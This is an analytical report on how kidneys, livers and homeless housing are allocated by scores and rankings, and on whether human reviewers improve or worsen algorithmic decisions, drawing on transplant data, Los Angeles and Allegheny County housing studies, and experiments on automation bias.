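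The procurement organisation then offers the kidney to patients in order, through their hospitals. Each transplant team must decide quickly, and if it refuses, the organisation offers the kidney to the next patient. A team may refuse because the patient is ill that day, or because its surgeons have little experience with kidneys that have extra arteries or come from older donors.

Each refusal prolongs the time a donated kidney is kept cold without a blood supply, and the longer this lasts, the greater the risk that it will work poorly or that nobody will take it. If ten hospitals in a row each took an hour to refuse, the eleventh would be considering a kidney that was ten hours older, and would have one more reason to refuse it. Neergaard (2026), in *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine*, reports that about one in five donated organs goes unused, usually because nobody found a recipient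 in time. Whether a kidney is used also depends heavily on its quality. In the year to October 2025, according to figures from He and colleagues, hospitals transplanted 97 per cent of recovered kidneys in the best quality band but only 33 per cent in the worst.

### Leaving the order

A procurement organisation that fears losing a kidney may stop working down the ranked list of patients, called the match run, and offer the kidney to a hospital it expects to accept it. That hospital can then give the kidney to any of its patients. This practice is called out-of-sequence allocation. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the national rules, defines it more strictly in *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* as an offer, acceptance or transplant that departs from the match run and is inconsistent with OPTN policy.

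Under that definition these are breaches of the rules, but the procurement organisations disagree. Their association, AOPO, calls the practice a "rescue pathway" and says federal policy addresses it. The US health department has advised the OPTN that a federal rule on avoiding waste lets transplant hospitals choose a different recipient if the organ would otherwise be lost, but does not let procurement organisations make out-of-sequence offers.

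About 1 in 45 transplanted organs went out of sequence in 2018 and nearly 1 in 5 in 2024, according to He and colleagues. In data from Yu and colleagues, out-of-sequence kidney transplants rose from 328 in 2020 to 4,595 in 2024, when they made up 22.6 per cent of all kidney transplants from deceased donors.

Researchers have suggested several causes for the rise. Procurement organisations have been recovering more kidneys that are hard to place, and hospitals often refuse kinds of organ that their stated criteria allow. Two rule changes may also have contributed, although they cannot have started the rise, which began in 2019. In 2021 the OPTN replaced local allocation areas with circles of 250 nautical miles around the donor hospital, which lengthened journeys and brought more hospitals into each match run. A rule published in 2020 put pressure on procurement organisations, because under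 it CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, judges them partly on how many organs are transplanted.

### Two kidneys from one donor

Researchers have to know how good a kidney was to judge whether it needed rescuing, and the official score is a rough guide. Yu and colleagues therefore compared kidneys from the same donor, so that the donor's age and health were identical for both. They began with 15,602 kidneys from 8,544 donors between 2020 and 2024, where at least one kidney had gone out of sequence. In 4,313 of these cases, one kidney went to a patient in the normal order and the other went out of sequence.

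| Typical figures for the 4,313 pairs | Kidney placed in order | Kidney placed out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's place on the list | 9th | 462nd |
| Hours without a blood supply | 19.4 | 24.1 |
| Distance travelled, in nautical miles | 122 | 164 |
| Recipient's years on dialysis, if any | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Recipients who had not yet started dialysis | 10% | 17% |
| Recipients with private insurance | 23% | 29% |
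| Women | 43% | 34% |
| Black recipients | 40% | 32% |
| White recipients | 51% | 55% |

The out-of-sequence kidneys therefore went to people who had spent less time on dialysis and were more often male, White or Asian, privately insured and educated to degree level. These allocations passed over people higher on the list, often hundreds of them, whose hospitals may never have known that a kidney was available.

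Procurement organisations also departed from the ranking much earlier in the list over time. In these pairs, they typically did so at the 393rd patient in 2020 and at the 28th in 2024, although a common definition of a hard-to-place kidney requires 100 refusals. The typical number of hospitals offered the kidney before the departure fell less sharply, from 14 to 10, because one hospital can have dozens of patients on a list.

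The out-of-sequence kidney spent nearly five hours longer without a blood supply than the donor's other kidney and travelled further, so leaving the order did not speed up the transplant. Even in 2024, only 15 per cent of these kidneys went to the hospital that had accepted the donor's first kidney, although that hospital had already shown it would take an organ from that donor. Yu and colleagues find this hard to explain if the aim was efficiency, though they accept that a hospital might not want to take the same risk twice.

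Patients did about equally well whether they received a kidney in or out of sequence. The estimated death rate was 11 per cent lower among recipients of out-of-sequence kidneys, but the uncertainty ranged from 25 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Defenders of the practice can say that it saved working kidneys from being discarded, though critics can answer that kidneys this good may have been transplanted anyway.

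The comparison includes only kidneys that reached a patient, so it cannot show how many would have gone to waste if the organisation had kept to the list. Nor does it show that leaving the order caused the extra five hours, because the second kidney might have taken just as long to place in sequence. Two kidneys from one donor can also differ. One may be damaged, which the national data do not record, and right kidneys usually have a shorter vein, which makes them harder to implant. Right kidneys made up 58 per cent of the out-of-sequence group. That is roughly the share we would expect if the side determined which kidney went out of sequence in about 15 per cent of pairs and made no difference in the rest, so this difference alone probably explains only a minority of cases.

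### When a hospital skips its own patients

Transplant teams can depart from the ranking without help from a procurement organisation. In list diving, a hospital refuses a kidney for its higher-ranked patients and accepts it for one lower down. There may be a good medical reason, such as the size of the kidney, but the team may also have decided that one patient should have a transplant now and the others would do better to wait.

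Gupta, Huang and Martin (2026), in *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs and targeted kidney utilization decisions*, looked for such choices in the timing of hospitals' replies. After excluding cases with an obvious justification, such as child patients and multi-organ transplants, they counted a transplant as deliberately targeted if the hospital turned down at least four higher-ranked patients in a single batch, either when it accepted the kidney for the recipient or afterwards. Of 27,793 transplants from 2015 to 2018, 1,968 (7 per cent) met this test, and 138 of 231 hospitals had at least one.

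If the hospitals were choosing well, either the recipients or the skipped patients should have benefited. Gupta and colleagues found no clear gain for either. One year later, 93.9 per cent of the targeted recipients were alive with a working kidney, compared with 94.9 per cent of other recipients. After adjusting for differences between patients and donors, targeted recipients did half a percentage point worse in one estimate and 0.4 points better in another, which allowed for hospitals choosing them deliberately. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the second estimate was very imprecise. Survival over ten years was also similar.

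Being skipped seems to have lengthened patients' waits. Skipped patients who eventually got a kidney had waited 3.2 years on average, compared with 2.5 years for recipients whom no hospital had skipped in this way. Part of that gap may exist because patients who wait longer have more chances to be skipped. Gupta and colleagues also estimated that 99.5 per cent of the skipped patients who got a kidney had missed at least one earlier kidney that offered the same or a better chance of surviving the first year. The first such kidney came an average of 8.4 months before their transplant.

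That figure is less damning than it looks, because a patient may have missed many offers, and only one had to match the kidney they finally received. The skipped patients also ended up with better kidneys. Their average donor score was 44 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the kidneys they missed, and lower is better. A better kidney may keep someone off dialysis for years longer without changing their chance of surviving the first year. Many patients would want to decide for themselves whether that is worth eight more months of waiting, but hospitals often make the decision for them.

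### Rescue or favouritism?

The transplant surgeon Giorgakis and his colleagues think that proper use of out-of-sequence allocation saves organs and is morally justified. They say the match run can waste hours on distant hospitals that were always going to refuse an older kidney. A study of one hospital gives some support to the idea that discretion can be sensible. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation* (Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues, 2026) examined 498 transplants at the University of Wisconsin, 89 of them out of sequence. The out-of-sequence recipients were older and at lower risk of rejection, which fits an attempt to match the kidney to a suitable patient. They did not differ from other recipients in race or sex, and their survival over four years was similar. But they had waited 13 months less, and nobody had kept a standard record of why each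 kidney was allocated out of sequence.

DPC (2025), an organisation led by dialysis and transplant patients, asked the government to find out whether departing from the ranking reduces waste at all. The OPTN notes that the share of organs going unused rose during the same years as these departures. This is weak evidence that departures don't save organs from going unused, because a growing supply of hard-to-place organs would increase both.

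A comparison by He and colleagues of the years before and after November 2024 is more informative, because the share of transplanted kidneys that went out of sequence fell from 20.2 to 16.8 per cent. If those departures had been saving many kidneys, more should then have gone unused, but the share of recovered kidneys that hospitals transplanted rose from about 70 to 72 per cent. The scoring of kidneys changed at the start of the second year, and procurement organisations recovered fewer of them, so the comparison can't settle whether the departures save kidneys.

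Out-of-sequence placement could plausibly rescue kidneys in the worst quality band, where most go unused. The out-of-sequence share in that band stayed at around 30 per cent. In the best band it was 8 per cent before the change and 5.6 per cent after it, but hospitals use nearly all of those kidneys anyway, so there was little waste to prevent. A procurement organisation should find it harder to justify skipping patients when it places one of these kidneys.

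A different rule could remove much of the need for discretion over the kidneys that do need rescuing. Giorgakis and colleagues want the system to offer older kidneys first to older patients who live nearby. Eurotransplant, which allocates organs across several European countries, began doing this in 1999 for donors and recipients aged 65 or over. Within five years, the supply of kidneys from elderly donors doubled and older patients' waiting time fell, and survival was no worse.

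### What regulators did in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, ordered it to tighten its policies and collect better data on the rates and causes of out-of-sequence allocation (HRSA, 2025). The existing records were poor. Staff enter a code when they skip a patient, but one code means only "other". Yu and colleagues had to search the notes accompanying that code for words such as "expedited" and "aggressive" to identify departures. They may still have missed some, because some hospitals enter ordinary refusals for patients who were never really considered.

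HRSA (2025) pointed out in an August memo that the OPTN also had no administrative definition of an offer. Without one, an auditor can see who received a kidney but can't always tell who had a real chance to accept it.

That month the government launched a public dashboard showing departures by organisation. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* reports that 15.2 per cent of organ allocations were out of sequence in June 2025. The decline had therefore begun before the dashboard appeared, and the agency had already credited the February directive with improving compliance. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the agency had also built compliance reports for all 55 procurement organisations. The OPTN planned to require staff to document a justification whenever they used the "other" code.

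Regulators are also trying to write rules for justified departures from the ranking. A proposed fast track would set criteria for hard-to-place kidneys and a time limit for replies. In one version, several hospitals could consider a kidney at once, but it would still go to the highest-ranked patient whose hospital accepted. This would save time without letting anyone pick the recipient.

Auditors must be able to check the criteria. Under an earlier draft, any kidney counted as "hard to place" if it had been without a blood supply for more than six hours when it was accepted. But members of the OPTN's data committee objected that the current system cannot establish how long a kidney had been cold when staff first offered it out of sequence, according to OPTN (2025). An organisation could also reach six hours by working slowly. In April 2026, the workgroup presented the board with a definition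 that requires electronic documentation of every offer, but several parts of the reform were still in development or paused (OPTN (2026)).

To be useful, records of out-of-order offers would have to cover kidneys that went unused as well as those that were transplanted. If staff noted the time, the refusals so far and their reason whenever they departed from the ranking, auditors could compare those kidneys with similar ones offered in order and count how many in each group went unused. They could also see which hospitals received the out-of-order offers.

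### The formula for livers in the UK

In the UK, the main dispute about livers concerns the ranking itself. Until 2018, transplant centres generally chose which of their own patients would receive a liver from their area. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation, then introduced a national scheme for most livers from brain-dead donors. These livers go first to the patient with the highest Transplant Benefit Score, except in the most urgent cases.

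The score is an estimate, based on 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, of how many more of the next five years the patient would live with this liver than without a transplant. Suppose a 60-year-old would live 4.3 of those years with the liver and 2.5 without it, a gain of 1.8. A 30-year-old might live 4.8 years with it and 4.2 without it, a gain of 0.6. The older patient ranks above the younger one, even if the younger one would gain decades after the fifth year.

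*Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* (Attia and colleagues, 2024) found that the score did tend to put older patients with chronic liver disease ahead of younger ones. There is a case for the five-year limit, since longer predictions are less certain and the 60-year-old in the example is in more immediate danger. But setting the limit is an ethical choice, because it determines how much a young person's later life counts.

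This problem arises when everyone follows the score, so auditing departures from the ranking would not reveal it. Researchers found it by comparing the scores of patients of different ages. As with motor neurone disease in Australian home care, changing the formula would also help patients whom individual overrides would miss.

Correcting a formula may have less effect than its designers expect if people can still refuse its results. In October 2024 the OPTN removed the donor's race and hepatitis C status from the American kidney score. According to He et al., the number of kidneys from Black donors in the best band rose from 300 to 711 in a year. In the large 35–85 per cent band, however, hospitals used 73 per cent of kidneys from Black donors, down from 79 per cent, while their use of other donors' kidneys rose. Surgeons may still have been rating kidneys from Black donors lower themselves.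 Or rescoring may have moved the better kidneys into higher bands and left the weaker ones behind. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor would need to compare refusals of medically similar kidneys, using the reasons hospitals gave at the time.

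## Has scoring made housing for homeless people fairer?

Homeless services in the United States also rank people for scarce housing, often based on what they are willing to tell a stranger in an interview about drugs, violence and mental illness. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has replaced most of those interviews with predictions from public records. Black and white people's scores there became more similar, but the racial gap in who got housing did not clearly shrink.

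### From separate waiting lists to one queue

Organisations that house homeless people traditionally kept their own waiting lists, and their staff had a large say in whom they took. A person with a persistent caseworker could get a flat ahead of someone in worse health whom nobody had put forward. According to the USC Center for AI in Society's *CESTTRR Final Report 2023* (2023), the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has since 2012 required the communities it funds to assess people in a standard way and give priority to the most vulnerable. Under this system, called coordinated entry, the organisations in an area share one queue, usually ordered by score.

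That score most often came from the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), a survey that two consultancies, OrgCode and Community Solutions, released in 2013. A caseworker reads out the questions and adds up the points. The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.’s Homelessness Scoring System* (2023) describes the Los Angeles version for adults, in which scores range from 0 to 17. People aged 60 or over start with one point, and each of 16 items on housing history, risks, daily life and health can add one more. For example, a person gets the point for risk of harm if they have been attacked since becoming homeless, or have threatened or tried to harm themselves or anyone else in the past year. Someone attacked once scores the same on this item as someone who is attacked every month and has attempted suicide.

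According to Coda Story, the survey's makers designed it to suggest what type of help would suit a person, not to order a queue, and OrgCode later complained that cities were misusing it. In Los Angeles, a score of 8 or higher leads to a recommendation of permanent supportive housing, which is a subsidised home with continuing help from support workers. The survey only has to separate high needs from low ones to make that recommendation. Deciding who gets the next flat takes more precision, because the scores have to be accurate enough that a person with 12 points really is worse off than a person with 11.

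The survey Los Angeles has used to score homeless people seems to be poor at identifying who is most vulnerable. The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024) reports that researchers at two universities in the city compared people's scores with records of what happened to them later, such as jail or death. They concluded that the survey was "not much more accurate than a random guess" at predicting vulnerability.

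### Race and the Los Angeles scores

The Markup obtained 158,509 Los Angeles assessments from January 2016 to October 2022. It analysed 139,931 of them, leaving out families because the data gave demographic details only for the head of the household. This table shows the share of each group that scored high enough for top priority.

| Survey | White | Latino | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, 2016–2022 | 32% | 28% | 26% |
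| Adults, 2021 | 39% | 35% | 33% |
| Young people, 2021 | 67% | 56% | 46% |

The gaps persisted after The Markup adjusted for age, sex, veteran status, area and year. On every item in the survey, White adults were more likely than Black adults to get the point, with the largest difference on substance use (35 against 24 per cent).

A gap in scores doesn't prove bias, because one group may be in worse health. But the university researchers, who had data on later harm, also concluded that the survey favoured white people. Dennis Culhane, a professor of social policy, suggests that Black people may be more hesitant to describe their history with doctors or the police, perhaps because the questions carry a stigma.

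That fits the experience of Chantel Jones, a Black woman described in The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023). Jones scored too low for permanent housing on her first survey, and her caseworker could not tell her why. After a couple of years in a shelter, she took it again with a caseworker she trusted, said more about her drinking and mental health, and scored higher. About a year later she moved into a studio flat. The agency tells caseworkers not to volunteer the score or explain how scoring works, so applicants may not know that candid answers earn points.

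The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA) acknowledged "troubling racial disparities" in its assessments, but a spokesperson said researchers had found that these effects "were not actually reflected in housing placements". A 2018 LAHSA report found that Black people were slightly over-represented in its permanent housing programmes compared with their share of the homeless population, and Latino people slightly under-represented.

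The Markup could not test that reply because its data recorded only each person's latest status, and the "permanently housed" category included people who had found a home on their own. But high scores appear to help. Of adults who scored 17, more than 33 per cent were matched to a home and waiting to move in, compared with under 9 per cent of those who scored 11.

If scores affect who gets housing and favour white people, but placements don't favour them, something between the survey and placement must have helped Black applicants. It may have been caseworkers pressing for their clients, or the entry requirements of particular buildings. Nobody has separated these explanations, so we can't tell from the Los Angeles record whether human discretion corrected the survey's bias.

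### How staff work around the score

When a flat becomes available, staff called matchers look for a tenant. Two matchers told The Markup that they start with people who scored 17, 16 and 15, then move down the list until they find someone who meets the building's requirements, such as being a veteran or over 65. Caseworkers can influence the result before and after this search.

One non-profit had a client with terminal cancer who had not been homeless for long and so might have scored low. In such cases its staff go directly to LAHSA and argue that the survey has missed something. Few people would object to that exception. But some caseworkers are, in one matcher's words, "notorious for everybody on their caseload being a 17". A client with an inflated 17 is placed ahead of one whose caseworker followed the instructions and gave them a 14. Other clients lose points because their caseworker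 started a week ago and has had no training.

Pressure also comes from politicians. In *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025), a Los Angeles policymaker describes politicians phoning to demand housing for a particular person, regardless of that person's score. "We have to do it," the policymaker said. Coordinated entry was supposed to end this kind of favour, but a shared queue can do that only if every exception is recorded.

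Some places have reduced the survey's role. Los Angeles stopped ranking people strictly by score, so anyone with 8 or more points can now get priority, depending on other factors. By April 2026 it was training staff on a revised 19-item survey for adults, according to the notice *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training*. In October 2020, Seattle and its surrounding county stopped using the VI-SPDAT to rank people. They first ranked people by their medical risk from COVID-19 and then, from April 2023, mainly by how long they said they had been homeless. According to KCRHA's *Coordinated Entry Assessments* (2025), a presentation by the regional homelessness authority, that measure still relies on self-reporting, lacks equity and represents other known risk factors poorly.

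### Predicting harm from public records in Allegheny County

In August 2020, Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Housing Assessment. This tool mostly avoids the interview and predicts three kinds of harm in the next 12 months: a stay in jail, a mental health admission paid for by Medicaid, and four or more visits to an emergency room.

The predictions come from county records, including those on jail, courts, child welfare, health care and earlier use of homeless services. Race is not an input. The developers trained the models on 5,550 past assessments with 964 facts about each household. Each model gives a score from 1 to 20, and the software combines the three scores into a final score from 1 to 10.

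The county can predict all three harms because they leave a public record. Someone who gets sicker without going to hospital, or who is robbed every week, may be badly harmed in ways the models were not trained to predict.

Before the launch, the county commissioned an audit from the consultancy Eticas. Castillo, Martín Zamorano and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessment of the predictive system for risk of homelessness*, found no large racial differences in how often people received high scores. They also measured what share of the people who later came to harm had not received a high score. Among single adults who had a mental health admission, the tool missed 43 per cent of Black people and 49 per cent of white people. For jail, it missed more Black people (62 per cent) than white people (52 per cent). The gap between women and men was wider. Among people who made repeated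 emergency visits, the tool missed 57 per cent of women and 41 per cent of men.

Castillo and colleagues saw no large disadvantage for already disadvantaged groups, but recommended monitoring the results for women and using separate rules for veterans and under-18s. They applied a lenient standard, treating a difference as a problem only if one group's rate was more than 50 per cent higher than the other's. A tool that missed 41 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women would pass. They called the model accurate because standard alternatives did no better, but a model that meets that test could still miss about half the people it was meant to find.

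### The exception for people with thin records

The tool works badly for people the county knows little about. Staff must therefore use an alternative assessment, a short survey drawn from the old VI-SPDAT questions, if someone's record is less than 90 days old, they have recently moved to the county or have not lived there consistently, or they are fleeing domestic violence. Staff sometimes use it in other cases, but must give a reason. The higher of the two scores counts.

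In *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024) studied 6,542 assessments of single Black and white adults from before and after the change. They counted a person as served if a housing provider enrolled them, though enrollment does not guarantee a home.

| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Average VI-SPDAT score (1–16), before | 7.5 | 8.4 |
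| Average prediction score (1–10), after | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Served, before | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Served, after | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Given the alternative assessment | 11.8% | 24.5% |
| Served, among those given it | 15.4% | 30.0% |

The new scores no longer favoured white clients, and staff decisions followed them more closely than before. But white clients were still more likely to get a place. Most of the gap was among people who took the alternative assessment. The figures imply that providers served about 21 per cent of the other white clients and 20 per cent of the other Black clients.

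White clients took the alternative twice as often as Black clients, and differences in the county's data could explain this even if no caseworker was prejudiced. The county had better data on Black clients, while white clients were less likely to have lived there consistently and had used fewer of its services. An exception for people with thin records will mostly help whichever group tends to have them.

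Counting the higher score can also favour people who have two scores, even if neither is accurate. The average roll of a ten-sided die is 5.5, but someone who rolls twice and keeps the higher number averages 7.15. In Allegheny the correlation between the two scores was −0.02, so they were about as unrelated as two rolls. The second score may still be a fair correction, because a person with no county records can look safer than they are. Among people who received no housing, the county could check whether those who scored 8 on one assessment later came to harm as often as those who scored 8 on the other.

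The evidence on the exception is weak. Only 399 people took the alternative assessment, and white clients were more often chronically homeless or disabled, which affects what they qualify for. After Cheng and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the racial gap in this group remained nearly as large but was no longer statistically significant. The pandemic also overlapped with the change. The paper discloses that one of its authors led the tool's development, though its main finding is unfavorable to the tool.

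Abolishing the exception would probably narrow the gap, but it would leave newcomers and people fleeing violence with scores based on almost no data. The county could keep the exception but change how these people are scored, for instance by using the survey score alone when records are too sparse to trust. It would also have to audit the exception together with the main score. The Eticas audit tested the predictive models before launch, so it could not have found a disparity that arose from how staff used the alternative.

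### What Los Angeles policymakers want from AI

Johnston and colleagues interviewed 13 people who shape Los Angeles' housing policy and showed them a proposed system that would assign each homeless person to one of three queues, for support services only, short-term rental help or permanent supportive housing. Each queue would be served in order of arrival. Like Kube, Das and Fowler's software, the system is meant to put each household where the help will do the most good. Its designers predict about 300 more successful exits from homelessness, a gain of 2 per cent.

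One version of the system could give each racial group supportive housing at the same rate, and another could make each group equally likely to leave homelessness successfully. These goals can conflict because a group that faces more discrimination from private landlords may need more supportive flats to leave homelessness at the same rate as others. The choice matters in Los Angeles, where a LAHSA committee found that Black people received supportive housing at equal or higher rates than others but returned to homelessness much more often. The policymakers did not agree on which version to prefer.

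Most of them had mixed feelings about AI matching at first. By the end, four were more positive, and one opposed it throughout. Their interviewer was an AI specialist who presented the system's benefits, so the shift is weak evidence of how they would react to using it. Many distrusted the data it would learn from, which they called "messy" and "really crappy", and several believed that clients or caseworkers exaggerated survey answers. They still wanted people involved in the final match, although one warned that busy caseworkers might treat a suggestion as a rule. The predicted gain assumes that staff follow every recommendation, so nobody knows how much would remain if they could refuse.

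Language models could also rank households, but the small ones that Pokharel and colleagues tested in St. Louis changed the order from one run to the next. Using them would in effect put families near the front of a queue in an unannounced lottery with unknown odds.

### When there are very few places

Even a score that treats individuals consistently can produce large differences between groups when places are scarce. Moon and Guha show this with October 2024 data from Toronto's shelters and an invented rule that houses families before single adults. The rule ignores refugee status, but refugees more often come in families. If the city can house 5 per cent of shelter residents, 5.5 per cent of refugees get a home, compared with 4.4 per cent of everyone else. An official may see a gap of only about one percentage point, but to someone who isn't a refugee, it means that refugees have a 26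 per cent better chance of being housed. Reserving 70 per cent of places for families and 30 per cent for single adults cuts that advantage to 13 per cent, but some families then wait longer so that single adults can be housed.

Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, ask what happens as the ranking gets more accurate. Suppose each person has a true level of risk, *Z*, and the average in group A is higher than in group B by a gap, Δ. The algorithm sees only a score:

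*Y* = ρ*Z* + √(1 − ρ²) ε

Here ε is random noise, and ρ is how closely the score follows true risk, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Everyone with a score above a cut-off *t* gets help, and *t* rises as places become scarcer. When *t* is high, the ratio between the two groups' chances of getting help grows roughly in line with e<sup>*t*ρΔ</sup>, so scarcity and accuracy amplify each other's effect.

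In their simulation, the groups are equal in size and Δ is half a standard deviation. With a perfect ranking and places for 5 per cent of people, 7.4 per cent of group A and 2.6 per cent of group B get help. The other figures in this table come from the same model.

| | Places for half of people | Places for 5% of people |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy ranking (ρ = 0.4) | A 54%, B 46% (ratio 1.2) | A 6.0%, B 4.0% (ratio 1.5) |
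| Perfect ranking (ρ = 1) | A 60%, B 40% (ratio 1.5) | A 7.4%, B 2.6% (ratio 2.8) |

Moon and colleagues conclude that imprecise rankings, including those caused by officials' discretion, have unintentionally given the lower-ranked group some protection. They found the same pattern in two real datasets, neither about housing. One included a language model's scores for 583 Toronto families, based on child welfare case notes, and the other included predictions of breast cancer deaths in the United States.

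But a wider gap is not always unfair. In the cancer data, Black patients had a higher predicted risk of dying. With places for 5 per cent of patients, the model would select 8.8 per cent of Black patients and 4.5 per cent of white patients. It would be odd to add noise to bring those figures closer together. Noise also sends help to people who need it less. In the simulated example with places for 5 per cent, the average risk of the people helped is 2.1 standard deviations above the population average under the perfect ranking, but 0.9 above it under the noisy one. Moon and colleagues accept that their result does not show whether a particular disparity is harmful.

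The result is more worrying when the gap comes from how need is measured rather than from a real difference in need. Allegheny's old survey scored white clients 0.9 points higher on average, about a third of the typical spread in scores. In the same model, that gap would make white clients about twice as likely as Black clients to be in the top 5 per cent. If the gap existed only because Black clients trusted the interviewer less, a small average error would put them at a large and unfair disadvantage in reaching the front of the queue.

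Moon and colleagues suggest grouping similar scores into bands and drawing lots within each band. That would suit a survey in which the difference between an 11 and a 12 isn't reliable. Los Angeles' threshold of 8 already works somewhat like a band, but who is chosen from it depends on other factors, such as whether a person already has the identity documents needed to move in. Choosing people who have their documents speeds up moves but, unlike a lottery, favours those who are easier to house.

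None of these methods increases the supply of housing. When Castillo and colleagues described Allegheny's queue, about 550 households were waiting for some 50 places a month. A more accurate score or a careful reviewer could improve the choice of which 50 households get a place, but about 500 would still be waiting. The shortage may get worse in Los Angeles, where LAHSA reports that HUD announced on 11 June 2026 an immediate suspension of all its funding to the agency and the area's homeless services. Filling empty flats faster would help, and Los Angeles City Council's *Housing and Homelessness Committee Report* (December 2025) recommended that city agencies examine what drives vacancies in supportive housing.

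## Do human reviewers catch the algorithm's mistakes?

In housing and organ allocation, staff have departed from the ranking for good and bad reasons, and the records rarely show which were more common. Experiments can give better evidence because the researchers know which of the algorithm's results are wrong. A few agencies have also let researchers study their staff at work. Both kinds of study test the assumption behind mandatory review, that officials who check an algorithm's results will remove more mistakes than they add.

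### A reviewer's two rates

The effect of review depends on the algorithm's accuracy, the reviewer's correction rate (the share of wrong results they correct) and the reviewer's spoiling rate (the share of right results they make wrong). Suppose an algorithm approves or rejects 1,000 applications for home care and gets 100 of them wrong.

| Invented reviewer | Wrong results corrected | Right results spoiled | Mistakes after review |
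|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 100 |
| Careful | 50% (50) | 2% (18) | 68 |
| Timid | 10% (10) | 1% (9) | 99 |
| Overconfident | 50% (50) | 10% (90) | 140 |
| Changes one result in ten at random | 10% (10) | 10% (90) | 180 |

The careful and overconfident reviewers each correct 50 mistakes. But the algorithm gets nine results right for every one it gets wrong, so a reviewer who spoils even a modest share of the right results adds many new mistakes. The agency could not tell which reviewer it had by counting overrides. It would need to know whether more than half of the changes were right.

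That rule treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If a wrong denial does three times as much harm as a wrong award, a reviewer who changes denials to awards reduces total harm even when only a third of the changes are right.

Automation bias lowers the correction rate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two forms of it. In an omission error, the official misses a problem because the software did not flag it. In a commission error, the official acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it. Time pressure and complex tasks make automation bias worse, while having to answer to others reduces it. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, can raise the spoiling rate because people ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes.

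Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, measured both rates in an experiment with 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles, recruited from non-profit organisations that help clients apply for food assistance. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53 to 100 per cent.

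On 35 questions for which some participants saw a wrong chatbot suggestion, caseworkers were right 38 per cent of the time without a chatbot, 73 per cent with a right suggestion and 18.5 per cent with a wrong one. Treated as reviewers of the chatbot, they corrected 18.5 per cent of its wrong suggestions and spoiled 27 per cent of its right ones. At those rates, they would reduce mistakes only if the chatbot were wrong more than 59 per cent of the time.

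Those 35 questions were harder than the rest, but the wrong suggestions also lowered accuracy on easy ones, from 75 to 30 per cent on the four easiest. Over the whole test, caseworkers whose chatbot was 96 to 100 per cent accurate still got about a quarter of the answers wrong. Caseworkers could not tell good chatbots from bad ones, as the correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04.

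The caseworkers cover a dozen or more programmes and do not decide claims, and Gosciak and colleagues asked them not to look anything up. An official who decides claims and can consult the rules would probably do better. But the result does not depend on how good chatbots were in 2025, because the researchers set the chatbot's accuracy themselves.

### Green's argument against relying on review

The best-known criticism of mandatory review, by Green, came before most of this evidence. Green collected 41 laws, proposals and official documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

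Green argues that none of these approaches works. An agency can get round a restriction on fully automated decisions by having an official sign them. Discretion does not help if officials use it badly, as they usually did in the studies Green reviews. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

"Meaningful" review usually means that the official can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works and weighs all the relevant information. American judges can already disagree, and Green finds that they mostly make decisions worse when they do. Explanations can lead people to trust wrong advice more. Automation bias also persists after training and after explicit instructions to check the system.

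The reviewer's job is also contradictory. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts more accurately than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge when it is wrong, which can be harder than making the prediction themselves.

Green argues that a review requirement that doesn't work is worse than none, because it reassures the public that a flawed algorithm is safe to use and shifts blame from the leaders who chose the algorithm to the staff who operate it. EDPS (2025), the European Union's data protection supervisor, accepted part of this argument, warning that adding a human does not in itself produce better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability.

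Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, in a public report that voters or their representatives could reject. Some uses would be banned however accurate the algorithm became. For the rest, the agency would assess how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in rigorous, open tests. A trustworthy algorithm could mostly decide alone where little discretion is needed. Otherwise people would decide by default, and the agency could add an algorithm only if research showed that it improved their decisions.

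The agency would also have to test human review before launch, first with members of the public in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then with its own staff. Once the system was running, it would have to keep monitoring overrides. Australia's aged-care department ran neither test before it barred overrides, so Green's argument gives that ban little support unless deciding how much home care someone needs takes almost no discretion.

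Green's conclusion is limited by the studies behind it, many of which involved bail judges or laypeople making predictions online. Green also concedes that it is "an open empirical question" how far better training and design could improve oversight. Several researchers have since tried to answer it.

### Do people and algorithms do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a reviewer does. The paper reports differences in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary within a study.

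On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the AI was better than the person, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone, and when the person was better, it did 0.46 better than the person alone.

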